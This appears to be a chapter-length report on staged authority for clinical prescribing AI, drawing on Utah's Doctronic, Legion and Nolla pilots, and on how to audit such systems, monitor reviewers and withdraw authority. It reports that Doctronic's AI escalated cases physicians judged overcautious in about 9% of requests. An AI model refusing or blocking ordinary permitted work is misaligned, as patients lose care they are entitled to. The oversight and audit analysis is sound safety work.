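Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of authority for AI in medicine. At the first, the system looks for discrepancies and raises alerts but does not act. At the second, it makes recommendations and a person reviews them. At the third, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses, under continued supervision. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe four stages for AI agents.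 In the last, the agent works independently while people set policy and can audit what it does. Cheng, Cheng and Siu want people to step back only on "measurable improvements, not assumption". Neither set of stages includes an error rate that the system must reach.

Cheng and colleagues take driver assistance as their model. Early systems required hands on the wheel, and later ones let drivers briefly disengage as long as they kept watching the road. This middle stage is difficult because people monitor a machine poorly when it usually works. A service that no longer has a person approve every case therefore needs a way to check the system that doesn't rely on constant human attention.

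### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has been testing staged authority on real patients since January 2026. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can together waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months. The first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions much as the invented service does. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew drugs on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The AI must confirm the patient's identity, read the old label from a photograph, check it against a national prescription database, and ask about side effects, allergies, other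 medicines and recent tests.

The agreement provides three routes to a physician:

- The AI escalates a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. A newer prescription with a different dose is one trigger.
- The patient can ask for a physician at any point.
- The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can send it to a Doctronic physician.

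Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, has more specific triggers. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, its AI must escalate signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or mania, changes related to pregnancy, severe side effects and worsening symptoms. Urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days, and the clinician still has to decide the case after that.

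The newest of these pilots lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers adults without severe acne and limits the AI to approved treatments applied to the skin. All three pilots start with a physician approving everything and then loosen the review. The Nolla stages in the table come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

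| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Continuing samples |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |

Published accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology gives Nolla's second stage as 500 patients, with daily reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter scheme for pilots of this kind, in which two physicians independently approve every early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if, across hundreds of cases, there is at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI and no missed hard stops. A hard stop, such as a block on prescribing during pregnancy,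 is equivalent to a hard gate. Later audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

Such details affect what a stage can show, because two independent physicians miss fewer errors than one. Similarly, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in its second phase, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision for those 1,000 patients.

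### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians review 100 prescriptions and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. For 100 cases, this chance stays above 5% as long as *e* is below about 3%, so the clean record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

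This assumes that the physicians would have noticed every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, a clean record means only that they caught none, and *e* could be higher.

| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate, if reviewers catch every error | If reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Nolla's first stage can thus rule out an AI that is badly wrong, but not one that gives a wrong prescription to one patient in 25. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, because the patient can stop using it, but the same evidence would be far too weak for a blood thinner.

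Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and its first 250 patients could have been spread over nearly 200 drugs. If ten of them took blood thinners and all ten renewals were right, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26%. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state has since changed this rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Utah also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

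Hard stops have the same problem because few patients trigger them. If only 15 of the first 300 patients should be blocked and the AI blocks all 15, it could still miss up to 18% of such patients in the long run. Testers can test this better by submitting thousands of invented patients who are pregnant or under age, which puts nobody at risk. Utah has outside auditors stress-test the safeguards and review decision logs.

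Requiring a perfect record would also exclude good systems. The renewal system is wrong on 0.5% of requests in its top confidence band, so it would have about a 78% chance of failing a test that allows no errors in 300 requests. A test that tolerates a few errors needs more cases, such as the 2,000 checked for the service's contract.

TechRepublic reports that Legion's agreement requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold permits up to four disagreements. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing this first test, and one at 99% has about an 11% chance of failing. If a company could keep trying with a fresh 250 requests, the weaker AI would have an even chance of passing within five attempts. The rules should therefore limit the number of attempts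 or count all the results together.

### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months in May 2026, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. One of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

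Under a 95% threshold, the AI would fail on the first figure and pass on the second. The second is generous because nobody reviewed again the renewals that the first physician had accepted, so a second opinion could only raise the score. The gap between the figures may still reflect ordinary differences between physicians, who often disagree about how much information is enough. But a rule for promoting the AI has to specify in advance which figure counts.

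The physicians could also have agreed with the AI when it was wrong. They judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not have seen a side effect it had failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of these escalations, or about 9% of all requests, were overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But Utah's AI office considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Any tuning would also make the results weaker evidence about the tuned system, since they describe the AI before the change.

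In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board had already asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. The letter gives no evidence of how many errors those physicians catch, but it also cites limits on which drugs the AI may handle, which protect patients regardless of how well the physicians review its decisions.

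About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as minor-to-moderate at most. An outside team hired to attack the system found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. This is an encouraging start, but an AI that occasionally caused serious incidents could easily cause none in a few months with a small number of patients.

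### Why a low override rate can mislead

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest number for a service to collect. Earlier figures showed that it can hide differences between pharmacists. It can also hide differences between systems, as in these two services, which both have a rate of 2%.

| Invented counts per 1,000 reviews | Good system, attentive pharmacist | Poor system, inattentive pharmacist |
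|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 100 |
| Caught | 15 | 15 |
| Missed | 10 | 85 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mistakes after review | 15 | 90 |

The second service makes six times as many mistakes as the first, and all the extra mistakes are in recommendations that nobody changed. Its managers see the same override rate, and having an expert check the overrides would not reveal the difference, because 15 out of 20 were justified in both services.

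The managers can measure each pharmacist's catch rate by planting errors. Given 50 planted errors, the attentive pharmacist would catch about 30 and the inattentive one seven or eight. The managers can then estimate how many errors the system makes by dividing the number of real errors caught by the catch rate, which gives 15 / 0.60 = 25 in the first service and 15 / 0.15 = 100 in the second. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, so the managers should compare it with an expert's check of a random sample.

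Other routine measures are ambiguous in the same way. Utah's agreement with Doctronic adds two such measures in the second phase, how often patients ask for a physician and how often pharmacists do.

| What changes | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system escalates fewer cases | Requests became simpler | It stopped recognising difficult ones | Audit cases it did not escalate |
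| Reviews take less time | The screen improved | Pharmacists stopped opening records | Plant errors |
| Fewer patients ask for a person | They are satisfied | They can't find the button | Telephone a random sample |
| Pharmacies query fewer orders | There are fewer mistakes | Pharmacies assume somebody else checked | Audit orders they did not query |

Escalation rates need particular care because a company can save money by sending fewer cases to humans. The Utah Department of Commerce says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing from escalating less, and that companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly.

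### Auditing the cases that nobody reviewed

Planted errors test the pharmacists, who review 300 requests a day. The other 700 go out without review, and the only way to learn how many are wrong is to check a random sample. The auditor should decide each case from the original record before seeing what the system did, or the audit will repeat the system's mistakes.

Small audits find few errors. Suppose Nolla's weekly sample contains 50 prescriptions and 1% of all its prescriptions are wrong. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 39% (1 − 0.99^50). If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the chance of finding one falls to 26%. Six weeks of samples would have a 95% chance of including an error, but the reviewer would need ten weeks of samples to have a 95% chance of catching one.

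A rule that sets only a percentage to audit, such as 10% a month, gives much less protection at low volumes. A pilot that issues 200 prescriptions a month would audit 20 of them. At the same 1% error rate, that sample would have an 18% chance of including an error. A pilot that issues 10,000 would audit 1,000 and almost certainly find several errors. A small pilot needs to audit a larger share, so the rule would work better if it also set a minimum number of audits.

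The renewal service has to detect a rise in the error rate in its top band from 0.5% to, say, 1.5%. At 50 audits a week, it would check 500 requests in ten weeks and expect two or three errors at the old rate, or seven or eight at the new one. If it investigated whenever it found six or more, it would have about a 4% chance of investigating needlessly when the rate hadn't changed, and about a 76% chance of detecting the higher rate. But over those ten weeks the system would handle 35,000 requests in the top band, and the higher rate would cause about 350 extra wrong renewals.

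Auditing 50 requests a day would give the same answer in two weeks, after about 70 extra wrong renewals, but it would take an expert more than four hours a day. The managers could audit at this rate for the first month after any change and then audit fewer requests. They could also sample risky drugs more heavily, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate.

### When to narrow authority at once

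Widening authority can wait for a large sample. Some events should narrow it immediately, before anyone knows whether the error rate has changed.

Evidence for the old version of a model may not apply to a new one. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after it has been accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did. The renewal service's contract lapses as soon as the version changes, so the managers should test a new version before installing it. They can run it on the same requests as the old version without letting it send any orders.

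An expert then needs to review only the requests on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 40 out of 2,000, reviewing those 40 is enough to tell which version makes fewer mistakes, because on the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The service still needs its ordinary audits to find errors that both versions make. If a vendor updates its model without offering a choice, pharmacists have to handle the requests until the tests are finished.

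A change in the mix of cases can raise the system's error rate even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose it makes errors on 0.3% of requests from patients under 75 and 2.3% of requests from older patients. If 10% of requests come from older patients, the overall error rate is 0.5%. If the service signs up several nursing homes and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 0.9%. Managers can see this shift in age long before an audit detects the errors. They need to narrow the system's authority only for the group that has grown, and the audit results for that group may show that the authority should have been narrower from the start.

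Under Utah's rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI immediately stops making independent decisions, and the service returns to full human review. One incident is weak evidence of the error rate, since a system that makes three or four errors a day will eventually harm somebody even when it performs as promised. But an incident can reveal a fault that affects other patients. If the system misread one hospital's potassium results, everyone whose results came from that hospital is at risk until someone fixes the fault.

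Full human review can take more staff time than a service has. For the renewal service, 1,000 reviews at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day, and its five pharmacists have 25 between them. Reviewing the top band would also add errors, as before, unless the system's error rate there had risen above about 1.6%. After an incident with a known cause, it would be better to review or hold only the affected requests. If the cause is unknown, the service may have to stop taking new requests and use its pharmacists for patients who are about to run out.

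If pharmacists start catching 40% of errors instead of 60%, another seven wrong renewals go out each day from the bands they review. The managers can detect this by planting 50 errors and setting an alarm for when pharmacists catch 24 or fewer. The alarm would go off about 6% of the time if the catch rate were still 60%, and about 90% of the time if it had fallen to 40%. The managers should then look for a cause, such as a longer queue, and meanwhile remove the riskiest drugs from the service. They should not send the pharmacists more cases, because the pharmacists' review is the part that is failing.

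Someone must also decide how the system regains the authority it lost. A long record from before the incident should not count in its favour if the cause was already present but unnoticed. The chief pharmacist needs a new sample of cases, collected after the repair and large enough to test the system on the affected drugs.

Authority can also end by default. Utah's agreements last 12 months, and the state may grant up to two one-year extensions. A company that wants to continue therefore has to ask, which is safer than leaving the system in place until somebody proves that it does harm. The state can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share patient data with outside auditors approved by the office if it removes identifying details. Outside audits matter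 because a regulator that sees only the company's own figures would have little basis for ending an agreement before something goes wrong.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe. The Utah Department of Commerce replies that its agreements do not affect federal authority. A federal decision against the software could therefore end the AI's authority, no matter how well it had performed.

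### Losing the skill to take over

Withdrawing authority works only if somebody can do the job without the system. A colonoscopy study published in 2025 raised the possibility that doctors lose this ability. It measured how often doctors found adenomas, which matters for preventing cancer. Sánchez reports that doctors working without AI found them in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards.

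The study compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as different patients or busier doctors, could have contributed to the result. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for certain patients once it was available, which would have changed which patients were examined without it. Sánchez considers the result a signal that calls for further research, and concluded in October 2026 that the evidence does not establish how large such losses are or how long they last.

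Other evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Bellos and Siskind (2025) on an AI agent that guides people through physical tasks such as cooking and battlefield medicine. People who had used it did better afterwards on their own. One possible explanation is that step-by-step guidance teaches the task, whereas a mark on a screen saves the doctor from having to look. By contrast, students in Vicente and Matute's experiment kept making their AI's typical mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. The students had learned something false within one session.

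If pharmacists suffered a loss as large as the one in the colonoscopy study, their catch rate would fall from 60% to about 47%, and four or five more errors a day would get through from the cases they review. The loss would matter more when the system was down and they had to make every decision themselves. Staged authority could also make it worse, because each widening takes more routine requests away from them. A pharmacist hired after the system arrived might never have handled an ordinary renewal alone.

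Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some of the work that the system could do, which here would give the pharmacists practice and let managers monitor their skill. If the five pharmacists each decided six requests a day without seeing a recommendation, this would take two and a half hours a day in total and produce about 600 unaided decisions a month. If their accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, their mistakes would rise from about 12 to about 30 a month. An expert could detect this rise by checking the cases where the pharmacists and the system disagreed. It is unclear whether six requests a day would be enough to preserve the skill, but the managers would learn if it was fading.

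The service could base its fallback plan on how many decisions its staff can safely make without the system. If five pharmacists can safely make 200 unaided decisions a day, the plan should cover 200 patients a day, starting with those whose tablets run out first. The service has to arrange with the other patients' doctors, before the system fails, where those patients will go instead.
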